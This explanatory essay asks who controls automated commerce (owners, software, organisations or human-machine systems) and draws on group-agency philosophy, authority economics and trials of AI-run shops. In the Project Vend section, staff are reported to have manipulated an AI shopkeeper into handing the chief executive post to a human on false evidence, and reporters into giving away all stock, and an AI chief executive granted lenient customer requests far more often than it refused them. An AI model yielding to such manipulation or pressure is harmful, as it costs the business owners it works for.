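# Who Controls Automated Economic Processes: People, Organisations or Human-Machine Systems

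## What it means to ask who controls an automated economic process

An automated economic process is a series of commercial steps, such as reordering stock, setting prices or moving goods through a warehouse, that software and machines carry out without a person reviewing each one. By the 1990s, businesses' computers were already sending purchase orders to one another, and lawyers were asking whether those orders were legally valid. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, lists supply chain management, online advertising, automated pricing and currency trading among the current uses in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. It found that most of these uses were routine and low-risk, or took place under frameworks that the parties had agreed beforehand.

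People disagree about who or what runs automated economic processes, and there is some case for employees, programs, companies and markets. The answer matters when somebody wants a process to behave differently or wants compensation after it goes wrong. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part arises because "agent" and "control" each have several meanings. Two people who seem to be arguing about the same automated purchase may be answering different questions.

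### The grocer's order

In a hypothetical grocery shop, software forecasts each night how many tubs of yoghurt will sell in the period that the next delivery has to cover. The owner has set a target of 60 tubs left in stock at the end of each period. On Tuesday the forecast is 400 tubs and the shop has 160, so the software proposes an order of 400 + 60 − 160 = 300. A planner can change, or override, that figure until seven in the morning. If the planner does nothing, the order goes out. The supplier's software checks the order against the supplier's stock and the shop's credit, and accepts it. A contractor's robots then pick the 300 tubs from the supplier's shelves.

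It can be hard to say who placed a grocer's automated order for yoghurt. The invoice names the grocer, but that identifies only the business. The owner never thought about the order, and the planner may have been doing something else when it was placed. The software calculated the quantity, but from a target that somebody else chose.

The planner could have stopped the order until seven, the owner could have stopped it by switching off the software, and the supplier could have refused it. The contractor could have halted the robots, which would have kept the tubs off the lorry but would not have cancelled the order.

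In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä studied an upmarket European supermarket chain where software proposes orders and one designated employee per product group in each store confirms or changes them. Employees left roughly 79 per cent of about 11,300 proposals for packaged meat and ready meals unchanged, and when they made changes they mostly ordered less. These counts are consistent with the software doing four fifths of the ordering, but also with the employees doing all of it and usually agreeing with the software, because the record is the same whether an employee considered a proposal or confirmed it by reflex.

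### What an agent is

Here, an agent is an entity that meets the three conditions the philosopher Christian List sets out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. It must have representational states, such as beliefs, which stand for how the world is. It must also have motivational states, such as desires or goals, which stand for how it would like the world to be. And it must be able to act on its surroundings in the ways its beliefs suggest will serve its goals. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

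The planner fits the same pattern. Suppose the planner knows that the local schools have closed for the holidays, believes that fewer lunchboxes will mean 40 fewer tubs sold, wants to avoid throwing yoghurt away, and cuts the order from 300 to 260. The belief and the goal together explain the cut. Without a password, the planner would still be an agent with the same belief and goal, but could not act on them by changing this order.

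The three conditions deliberately leave out feelings, consciousness and a human body. List thinks that well-organised companies and some robots can meet them, but that a collection of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street cannot. He also thinks that workers on strike bring something about together but remain individual agents rather than forming a group agent. A composite, meaning any candidate agent made of several people, machines or both, therefore needs more than cooperation among its parts to be an agent.

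*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agents by a profile of seven capacities instead of drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. The capacities include representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning, learning and working without outside intervention, and a system can have them to different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has these capacities only to a low degree, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some agency. They would ask how far the grocer's software is an agent, whereas List would ask whether it is one at all. They look for much the same core as List, though, which is a picture of the world, a goal, and behaviour that depends on both. A further problem is how to tell from the outside whether a system has that core, for instance by checking whether treating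 it as if it had goals helps to predict what it does.

### Three kinds of control

Controlling a process means being able to set, change or stop what it does and to have the change hold. It covers at least three powers: setting the process's goals, choosing its particular actions, and stopping or redirecting it once it is running.

Control of a driverless taxi is divided between the passenger, who names the destination, and the car, which works out how to get there. Chai and Railton think most current AI systems are like this, with people supplying the end goal and the system free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Economists studied divided control long before software had much to do with it. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) looked at organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk. They argued that such organisations survive partly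 because they keep proposing and carrying out decisions separate from approving and monitoring them. In the grocer's case, the planner has the chance to reject what the software proposes.

In the grocer's case the three powers are spread out as follows.

| | Sets goals | Chooses actions | Stops or redirects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sets the reserve of 60 tubs | Nothing on an ordinary day | Can change the target or switch the software off |
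| Planner | Nothing officially | Sets the quantity when overriding | Can cut, raise or cancel the order until seven |
| Grocer's software | Nothing | Works out the 300 tubs | Nothing once the order has gone |
| Supplier and its software | The supplier sets the rules for accepting orders | The software applies them to this order | Can refuse the order |
| Contractor and its robots | The contractor sets the rules for picking | The robots pick the tubs | Can halt the picking |

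The owner's control is broad and slow. If the owner raises the reserve from 60 tubs to 100, the next order grows by 40 tubs, and from then on the shop aims to carry 40 more than before, no matter who works the morning shift.

The planner's control takes effect quickly but may not last. Suppose the planner cuts the order to 260 but is wrong about the lunchboxes, and the shop sells 400 tubs. It ends the period with 20 tubs where the owner wanted 60. Because the software subtracts stock on hand when it calculates an order, its next proposal includes the missing 40. The override therefore delayed 40 tubs but did not change the total delivered. The supermarket software that Özdemir and Tenhiälä studied also takes into account the stock level left by an earlier override. By the definition above, the planner controlled Tuesday's order but had much less control over the process, because the next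 order reversed the change.

Whoever has the right to configure this kind of software decides how much power a planner has to override it. Özdemir and Tenhiälä note that a retailer can set it to block changes under conditions specified in advance, or to warn an employee who tries to make one.

The "nothing officially" in the planner's row also needs a caveat, because people bring their own goals to work. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, tracked 19,417 combinations of item and store at a supermarket chain and found that store managers consistently changed the orders the software advised. One explanation they considered is that the managers' incentives differ from the software's objective of minimising cost. A planner who overrides the software to avoid empty shelves has in effect added a second target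 to the owner's.

Some of the control on the supplier's side dates from long before Tuesday. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* provide for a framework agreement, a contract in which two businesses set the rules for later deals that their systems will conclude and perform automatically. If the grocer and the supplier signed one in January, people decided then on what terms the supplier would accept Tuesday's order, without knowing about any particular order.

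### Cause, agent, controller and responsible party

Suppose all 300 tubs arrive, but the shop has few customers during the school holidays and some of the yoghurt expires. Asking whose doing that was combines four questions: what caused the waste, what acted, who controlled the process, and who has to answer for it.

The waste had many causes, including the school holidays, the forecast, the owner's reserve and the planner's failure to step in. A school holiday is not an agent, and agents often cause outcomes that are not their actions. List gives the example of parents, who play a large part in making their children who they are but do not perform their grown children's actions or, normally, answer for them. Similarly, he says an employee may contribute causally to what a company does, even unwittingly, but it does not follow that the company's action is also the employee's.

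To ask what acted is to ask for the unit of agency, the entity to which one attributes the action. The law can determine whose order it is without settling that question. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a template for states to adopt, an order is not invalid just because no human reviewed it. The law attributes the order to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, and this "person" can be a company. To identify the person, a judge may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It makes no difference whether the person knew about the individual order. The drafters chose the word "action" over "decision" because they did not want to imply that software has a will of its own. A philosopher could still accept every article and hold that the software did the ordering.

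The third question, who controlled the process, cannot be answered with a single name, as the table shows. Its answer also differs from the answer to what acted. A planner who looks at the 300 and lets it pass has control over the order without having chosen the number. The software chose the 300 only in the sense that it calculated it, and it could not change the target used in the calculation.

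Who is responsible for the outcome is a separate question. Suppose a fault changes the grocer's order from 300 tubs to 30,000. Under the model law, the order is still attributed to the grocer, because surprise alone does not undo attribution. But under an optional article, the supplier may not rely on the order if the grocer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the grocer did not expect it. In a country that adopts this article, the grocer may not have to pay for the tubs, even though the order is attributed to the grocer. For this reason, UNCITRAL leaves liability to other law, though it accepts that attribution is usually the first step towards establishing liability.

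Moral responsibility requires more than agency. On List's account, the entity must also be able to make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them, have the information to do so, and control which option it takes. Many agents, including most animals, fail the first requirement. List thinks that when people answer for what a company or a machine has done, it is because they enacted it (as a planner does by knowingly sending the order), authorised it (as the owner did), or designed the arrangement that produced it (which would include whoever wrote the forecasting software). Under strict liability, which List discusses as an option for AI systems, the law makes an owner or operator pay for the harm regardless of control or fault.

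### The rival answers

Five candidates are in the running for the grocer's order and for processes like it.

- A person is in control, and the software is a tool. Those who say so may mean formal authority, the recognised right to decide, or real authority, which is effective power over what is decided.
- The software is in control, since it reads the stock, works towards a target and picks the quantity, usually with nobody looking.
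- The organisation is the agent. On this view the grocery company orders the yoghurt as a group agent, an organised collective that has goals and acts on them in its own right.
- People and machines act together as a human-machine ensemble, and the order is the product of their linked activities. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, take a network of this sort as their object of study when they ask what automation does to the people in it.
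- No agent is in control, because competition drives the process: a grocer who kept emptier shelves or paid more to fill them would lose customers to one who did not, and the ordering would go on much as before with other people and other programs doing it.

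## The view that a person or a piece of software is in control

Most people would say that the owner ordered the yoghurt, using software the way an earlier owner used a notebook and a telephone. On this view, the owner can have ordered the 300 tubs without thinking about them, just as someone who sets an alarm has arranged her own waking even though she is asleep when it rings. The rival answer, that the software ordered the yoghurt, becomes more plausible as the instructions given to the software get vaguer.

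### Software as the owner's instrument

Some of the support for the view that the owner is in control comes from methodological individualism, a position in the social sciences often traced to the sociologist Max Weber. It requires economic events to be explained ultimately by what individuals wanted, believed and did. "The shop ordered 300 tubs" is acceptable as shorthand. The full explanation is that the owner disliked empty shelves and set a reserve of 60 tubs, a programmer wrote a rule that adds the reserve to the forecast, and a planner saw no reason to step in. Once the explanation includes those choices and the sales figures, there seems to be no choice left to attribute to the software.

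Methodological individualism does less to rule out software as the controller than it may seem to. Its supporters refuse to treat companies as basic actors because companies consist of people, but that reason does not apply to a program. To rule out the program, they also need the premise that only humans have the relevant kind of goals and beliefs, which List, for one, rejects. Explaining an order by people's choices also becomes less informative when the software is complicated. If the rule is as simple as forecast plus reserve minus stock, anyone can trace an order for 300 tubs back to those choices. But if a system's own designers cannot tell why it ordered 300 tubs and not 500, a list of the people who built it and switched it on does not explain the size of the order.

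Economists who study ownership have a more practical argument. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, credit Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1990) with the point that owning an asset gives the owner the right to decide how to use it. No contract covers everything, and economists call the rights to decide what contracts leave open residual control rights. Suppose the grocer's contract with a software company covers how often the forecast runs, what it costs and who repairs faults, but not what happens when the council digs up the street and customers disappear for a fortnight. The owner can pause the ordering, halve the reserve or leave everything as it is, without asking anyone. The software has no such right, and the owner can replace it.

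More than one party may have ownership rights. The grocer owns the shop, but the software company probably owns the program and only licenses it, so it can withdraw a feature the grocer relies on. Defenders of the instrument view can accept this, since it only means that several people hold different rights. They have more trouble explaining rights that nobody uses. An owner who never looks at the orders has the same residual control rights as an owner who checks every one, but the second has much more influence over what the shop buys.

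### How a right to decide comes apart from deciding

Aghion and Tirole modelled the difference between formal and real authority. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it. Top executives may in turn strongly influence the board, and they often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

The model has two people, a principal (such as a chief executive) and a subordinate who investigates possible projects for her. Aghion and Tirole call the subordinate the agent, in the economist's sense of someone who acts for another, but "delegate" is less confusing here. There are at least three projects, which at first look the same. Each would affect the principal's profit and the delegate's private benefits, such as easier work or better career prospects. At least one would be so bad for each of them that choosing blindly is worse than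 doing nothing.

Events then run in four steps.

1. The principal decides which of them will have the formal right to choose.
2. Each investigates privately. The principal learns what every project would bring with probability E, and the delegate does so with probability e. Otherwise they learn nothing. Each can raise the probability by making more effort, which is costly.
3. Whoever lacks the formal right tells the other as much as he or she wishes to reveal.
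4. Whoever has the formal right picks a project, or none.

Suppose the principal keeps the right to decide. If she has learned what the projects would bring, she picks her favourite, whatever the delegate recommends. If only the delegate has learned this, she accepts his proposal, because she expects to gain something from it and might do far worse by guessing. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead. The delegate's choice therefore prevails only when he is informed, which has probability e, and the principal is not, which has probability 1 − E. The probability of both is (1 − E)e.

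The result varies greatly with how much the principal knows. The two examples here are an attentive owner and a mostly absent one, who both have the full formal right to decide.

| | Attentive owner (E = 0.9, e = 0.5) | Absent owner (E = 0.1, e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's choice prevails | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Delegate's choice prevails | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Nothing happens | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

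The attentive owner's delegate gets his way one time in twenty, while the absent owner's delegate gets his way more than five times in six. An outsider could not tell the two businesses apart from their contracts alone.

If the owner signs away the formal right, the delegate's choice prevails whenever he has learned enough to make one, which has probability e. If E and e stay the same, the delegate's share rises from 0.05 to 0.5 under the attentive owner, but only from 0.855 to 0.95 under the absent one. The increase equals E × e, the probability that both of them know enough to disagree. For the absent owner this is 0.095, so her formal right affects fewer than one decision in ten. In the full model E and e would change, because an owner who gives up the right investigates less and her delegate investigates more.

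How much an absent owner loses depends on whether the delegate wants what she wants. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a congruence parameter, α, which is above zero and at most one. If the delegate's favourite project goes ahead, the owner can expect α times the profit that her own favourite would have brought. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both people prefer the same one. If α is 0.8, the owner ends up with a project she would not have chosen in 0.855 × 0.2, or about 17 per cent, of cases. If α is 0.3, the figure is about 60 per cent. The delegate has the same real authority in both cases, but the owner loses far more in the second.

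Congruence also affects E. A principal who trusts her delegate's judgement has less to gain from investigating, so she investigates less and his real authority grows. The same happens when she has too much to do or has to decide in a hurry.

Aghion and Tirole had boards, managers and thesis supervisors in mind, so applying their model to software is only an illustration, and the probabilities above are invented. In the grocer's shop, E would be the chance that the owner knows enough about the coming days' demand to choose a quantity herself, and e would be the chance that the program's data are good enough for it to propose a sensible one. Congruence would be the match between the objective that somebody built into the program and what the owner wants. If the program minimises waste and the owner hates empty shelves, congruence is low even if the forecast is accurate.

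The comparison fails at one important point. A human delegate whose boss keeps overruling him stops bothering to investigate, and much of Aghion and Tirole's case for delegating depends on this. The owner can overrule a forecasting program every day without making its next forecast any worse, so she has one less reason to leave it alone. Her remaining reason is the time it takes to check the forecasts, which may be enough in a shop with thousands of products.

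A defender of the instrument view could reply that the principal chooses how hard to investigate. An owner who decides that yoghurt orders are not worth her attention is choosing how much control to exercise, and she can change her mind next week. I think this reply succeeds where checking takes little effort.

The view that a person is in control is weaker where the owner has too much to watch. Aghion and Tirole describe an overloaded principal who loses effective control and endorses many poor projects against her will.

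In an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation, the delegate acts without asking, but the principal can stop him afterwards at a cost. Suppose software places a shop owner's orders, and recalling one from the lorry costs £100. If the owner finds that a different order would have earned £60 more, she lets the lorry go, but she recalls it if the difference is £400. The software therefore has real authority except when its mistakes would lose her more than £100.

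### Software as an economic agent

The grocer's program is easy to see as an instrument because it has a narrow job and works towards somebody else's target. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider systems that are harder to see this way. They observe that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production, while developers have been building systems that take a general instruction, plan how to carry it out and make the transactions the plan requires. One such instruction is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Whoever gives it sets the goal but may not know what the system will sell, to whom or at what price.

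The case for calling such a system an economic agent rests partly on definition. Its builders design it to achieve objectives with the actions and information available to it, and economists describe a consumer or a firm in much the same way. Some experiments also support the case. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which large language models, the text-generating systems on which current AI agents run, chose as if they were weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, as the textbook economic agent does.

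Hadfield and Koh nevertheless do not equate these systems with people. Other researchers have disputed whether the models have stable preferences, and few have studied whether they have stable beliefs. In tests of strategic economic reasoning, the best model of 2024 scored only 33 per cent better than guessing. That result is old by the standards of the field, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Their deeper worry, which applies to every generation, is that nobody can write down everything they want, whether in a contract with a person or in an objective for a machine. Even if a system is clearly pursuing something, its builders therefore cannot be sure what it is.

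Residual control rights are valuable because they let the owner decide whatever a contract leaves open. An instruction to make $1 million leaves almost everything open. The owner keeps the right to make those decisions, but the software makes them hour by hour, and she may learn about them only afterwards. This complicates the argument from ownership, because she can own the business while the software runs it. The disagreement is over how often she has to use her right before it makes sense to say that she is in control.

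Owners may also have commercial reasons to stop exercising control. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which people and machines handle a decision one after another, and each may correct an error or introduce one. In the best arrangement, whoever has the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced goes last. Suppose a planner corrects 30 per cent of bad orders and spoils 10 per cent of good ones, a ratio of 3, while a program corrects 40 per cent and spoils 5 per cent, a ratio of 8. The program should then check the planner's work. Hadfield and Koh expect people to keep the last word for now, but do not think this is inevitable.

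Other writers would remove the human owner altogether. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes AI agents that have identities independent of any human operator, hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, own assets and make binding agreements. The argument from ownership would not apply to such agents, because no person would hold the residual rights. By contrast, *Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026) treats AI agents as economic actors that somebody designs, builds, operates, owns and eventually transfers, so the owner can still sell an agent even if it does a great deal of business.

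### Trials of AI-run businesses

Since 2025 a few small businesses have tested these ideas in practice. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems by giving them real tools and money, was involved in all those described here.

In the first phase of *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The instructions told the system, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

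Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, then announced that it would stop, but resumed within days. People also did some of the work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the refrigerator for an hourly charge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler. The instructions called Claudius the owner, but it had none of an owner's residual rights. Anthropic could change Claudius's tools, instructions or underlying model, and soon changed all three.

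The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, better software for tracking customers and costs, and a second AI system as chief executive. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The AI chief executive probably deserves little of the credit, since it granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. People introduced a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

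Anthropic also gave Claudius no means of paying suppliers, so that it would always check with a human before buying. Employees stepped in when things went wrong. The two AI systems were ready to agree a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When a member of staff convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a vote had gone a certain way, Claudius announced that a human colleague was now chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take the post back. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing a similar machine in their newsroom manipulated it into giving away its whole stock.

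The trials of 2026 gave the software more freedom. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, and gave an AI system named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the products, prices, opening hours and branding, and hired the staff. The human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. In a post under Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the system claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Its examples include ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making deals with artists and changing staff schedules. It refers broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". The post is weak evidence because it is the system's own account. It was partly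 a reply to a request for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, but it gave examples instead.

The shop has not yet made a profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*.

In mid-April Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI system called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. According to AP's *The barista is human* (2026), Mona was given short instructions to run the café at a profit, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if necessary. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café.

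Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. They later displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". When AP reported on the café in May, it had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-off costs. Business had not picked up by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the charges for running the AI model matched or exceeded the takings.

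Luna's most publicised decision was announced in August, when Andon Labs said it had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Andon Labs prompted it to look up its policies, then asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. It recommended dismissal only after being asked to think harder about whether the worker suited the job. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company was open about this, conceding in a statement quoted in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) that Luna had "needed a nudge".

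### Real authority or an owner who holds back

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Fortune, 2026). That seems close to the truth for routine purchases in the shop and the café. Control requires that a choice take effect, and Mona's choices did, since the baristas shelved what Mona bought. Mona can have been in control even though the choices were poor, because people who are firmly in control of a business also order too many supplies.

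The dismissal is a much weaker example. Andon Labs raised the subject, asked Luna for a judgement, asked again after a milder answer, and kept the final review. Petersson has said that a human employee would have fired the person much earlier, so the people questioning Luna may well have already had a view. If Luna had insisted on a warning and Andon Labs had accepted it, that would have been good evidence that Luna had real authority. Because the two sides ended up agreeing, the outcome cannot show whose choice prevailed. The same problem arises with the supermarket employees who left most of the software's proposals unchanged.

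Andon Labs is also an unusual owner. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal gives way because she does not know enough to do better. The founders of Andon Labs say they monitor every interaction, though they may not see orders before they go out. They also do not depend on selling candles for a living. Petersson has said that it is fine when parts of the automation fail, because the failures show how far away full automation is. A bad purchase can therefore be nearly as useful to them as a good one, whereas a café owner who needed the income might have cancelled the napkins. In the model's terms, congruence is high almost regardless of what the software does, so Andon Labs has little reason to interfere.

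The software can still have real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, which always exists alongside somebody else's right to overrule, even though people could have intervened and chose not to. The problem is that these people had a special reason to hold back, which another owner would lack. The trials fit contingent delegation fairly well, in which the software acts first and people step in when the stakes are high enough, as they did over the onion contract and the false chief executive. A more informative trial would have an owner who needs the profit and who writes down what she would order before she sees what the software has chosen. Researchers could then count the disagreements and record whose choice was carried out.

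Even if the software were clearly in control, "the software" could mean a model, a group of programs or a role that different models fill in turn. Fortune describes each of Andon Labs' businesses as running on a lead AI agent with others under it for purchasing, customer communications and logistics. Anthropic replaced the model behind Claudius, while the name and the shop stayed the same.

A similar doubt applies to the person on the other side. Andon Labs, a company, signed the lease on the San Francisco shop. If both founders resigned tomorrow, the company would still hold the lease and the right to take back Luna's credit card. That is hard to explain if the company's name is just shorthand for its founders and staff, as a methodological individualist would say.

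## The view that the organisation is the agent

A supermarket chain that replaced all its planners this year would still be trying to keep its shelves full next year. On the view that the organisation is the agent, this is because the chain has goals of its own and acts on them, and when its software orders yoghurt, the chain is ordering yoghurt. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, is an influential defence of this view.

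List and Pettit think that a company can meet the same three conditions as any other agent. Its sales records and approved forecasts might serve as its beliefs, and its business plan as its goals, while staff and machines carry out its actions. They do not think that a company has a mind that could exist without its members, and they try to attribute no more of a mind to a group than they need to explain what it does. List points out that a company can be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly about its direction, so long as nobody can explain its overall behaviour without treating it as one.

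### The indispensability argument

Alternatively, talk of what companies want could be a metaphor. "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" would then be shorthand for its managers, board members or shareholders intending this. List argues against this view from two premises.

1. We cannot make sense of what certain organised collectives do unless we treat them as agents with goals.
2. If we cannot explain how something behaves without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.

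It follows that we have a provisional reason to believe these collectives are agents.

List relies on the social sciences for the first premise. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. A profit-maximising firm may even fit the textbook picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being. List bases the second premise on how scientists decide what exists. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. This reason for belief is provisional, because a better theory might explain the same phenomena without them.

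The argument for group agency has to be made separately for each kind of collective, and many do not qualify as agents. Pedestrians and strikers do not, because each person's wants explain what they do. The same is true of villagers who mend a road together, even if they share an intention and all gain from cooperating. Humanity is a less obvious case, because one could roughly predict its behaviour by supposing that it intends to warm the planet, as Strohmaier (2019) observes in *Two theories of group agency*. List and Pettit exclude humanity because they require an agent's attitudes to fit together and its actions to follow from them, and humanity also closes coal plants, which conflicts with that supposed intention.

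Both premises leave room for doubt. An economist who treats a firm as a single profit-maximiser saves a lot of time, but this does not show that a longer explanation in terms of the staff would fail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, false theories sometimes explain things well too, so explanatory success is only initial evidence that a group has beliefs and goals. List and Pettit need a reason to think that explanations in terms of the members leave something out, and they find one in the arithmetic of voting.

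### A purchase that most of the assessors oppose

Suppose a company buys from a new supplier only if the price and the quality are both acceptable. Three assessors give their honest opinions of an offer.

| | Is the price acceptable? | Is the quality acceptable? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
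| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent, even though each assessor's are consistent. Two of the three assessors accept the price and two accept the quality, so under the company's own policy it should buy. Yet two of the three are against buying.

Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), he explains that he generalised it from a puzzle legal scholars had noticed, and he argues that any group with declared purposes will run into it. It need not be rare. If the three assessors judge price and quality independently, and each is equally likely to accept or reject either one, there are 64 equally likely combinations of opinions, and six of them (about 9 per cent) produce the conflict.

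The company cannot follow the majority on all three questions, so it needs a rule. Under a premise-based rule, it adopts the majority's answers on price and quality and therefore buys. Under a conclusion-based rule, it adopts the majority's vote on buying and does not buy. It must then reject at least one of the favourable verdicts on price and quality, and it needs a further rule to determine which. The assessors' opinions are the same in both cases, so they do not alone determine what the company does.

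A cleverer voting system would not solve the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any complete and consistent set of opinions that a member might hold;
- give every member's opinion equal weight;
- settle each question only by the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers for the group.

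The premise-based rule breaks the third requirement, since the company's answer on buying depends on the votes about price and quality.

In this example the company ends up with the same opinions as A, but adding a condition can give it a combination of opinions that no assessor holds. Suppose the delivery time must also be acceptable, and A objects only to the delivery time, B only to the quality and C only to the price. Each condition passes by two votes to one. Under the premise-based rule the company buys, although all three assessors think it should not.

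List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a position of its own. The assessors' opinions and the rule together completely determine that position, but one cannot find out whether the company favours buying by asking each assessor whether they do.

Having a position is different from having control. If the company buys against the advice of all three assessors, the company is the agent on this view, but the people who could have prevented the purchase are those who could change the rule or cancel the order.

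Suppose an AI model takes C's seat and gives the same answers. The result does not change, because the rule only counts answers. If the model is an agent, the company has become a mixed group, a group agent with both people and AI systems as members. Otherwise, two people and a measuring instrument are making the decision.

The replacement does affect who can influence the purchase. A and B disagree about the quality in the original example, so C's answer decides that question. If the model's developer, who has never heard of the offer, releases an update that makes the model slightly stricter, C may reject the quality, which would reverse the decision to buy. The number of seats can also mislead, because if the company gives B's seat to a copy of the model, the two copies will tend to agree, and whenever they do, they outvote A. The proof also assumes that each member is consistent. A model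 that accepted the price and the quality but advised against buying would contradict itself before the panel combined any votes.

### Companies as a kind of artificial intelligence

The purchasing rule is a computation that turns three answers about the price and three about the quality into a decision. A clerk with a pencil would reach the same result as a spreadsheet. Rohit Parikh coined the term "social software" for procedures and institutions, such as voting systems, that people can understand as computations.

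List goes further and suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. Humans and other animals are agents with biological hardware, robots have electronic hardware, and companies have social hardware, meaning people organised in a certain way. This draws on functionalism, the theory that something is a belief or a goal because of the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. A belief that a supplier is reliable could be a pattern in someone's brain, an entry in a database or the outcome of a committee's vote, provided that it responds to evidence and guides purchases in the right way.

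People who study companies and people who build AI systems share some problems, because both companies and AI systems have to combine information from several sources, keep their conclusions consistent and revise them when the evidence changes. The discursive dilemma is one such problem, and it could arise among three programs as easily as among three buyers.

Group agents also differ from AI systems in that they can do nothing unless some of their members act, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. The case for treating each as an agent separate from the people involved differs too. The voting results show that a company's opinions can differ from its members' opinions, even though they are determined by those opinions and the voting rule. List has no such proof for AI systems, but he does not think he needs one. One might reasonably expect a company's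 attitudes to reduce to those of its members because it consists of them, but a program does not consist of its designers and owners in the same way.

Someone who accepts that a supermarket chain is an agent therefore cannot deny that a program is one merely because it is not human, though they can deny it for other reasons. List suggests that some systems with limited capacities are best seen as advanced tools, and the grocer's forecasting program may well be one of them. The organisation view can be correct even if the program is not an agent, because the chain can use a tool to order yoghurt, as a person can.

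### Whether corporate agency is a useful fiction

Some critics accept the arithmetic but still deny that companies are agents. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, discusses three kinds of useful fiction that Pettit identified. The first is a figure of speech, as when a newspaper reports that a supermarket has "decided" to drop a brand. In the second, people treat a spokesperson or a ruling committee as the voice of the whole group. Thomas Hobbes thought of groups this way, and took the majority's voice to be everyone's. The third is a modelling device. A scholar may write that country A believes country B will cut its defence budget without thinking that countries believe anything.

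Pettit rejects all three. A figure of speech or a spokesperson has to represent somebody's opinions, but the discursive dilemma shows that there may be nobody whose opinions match the group's. Even the majority that Hobbes relies on may contradict itself. Against the modelling device, Pettit holds that a group really is an agent if treating it as one reliably works. List is more cautious, and counts successful prediction as good evidence of agency but not as agency itself.

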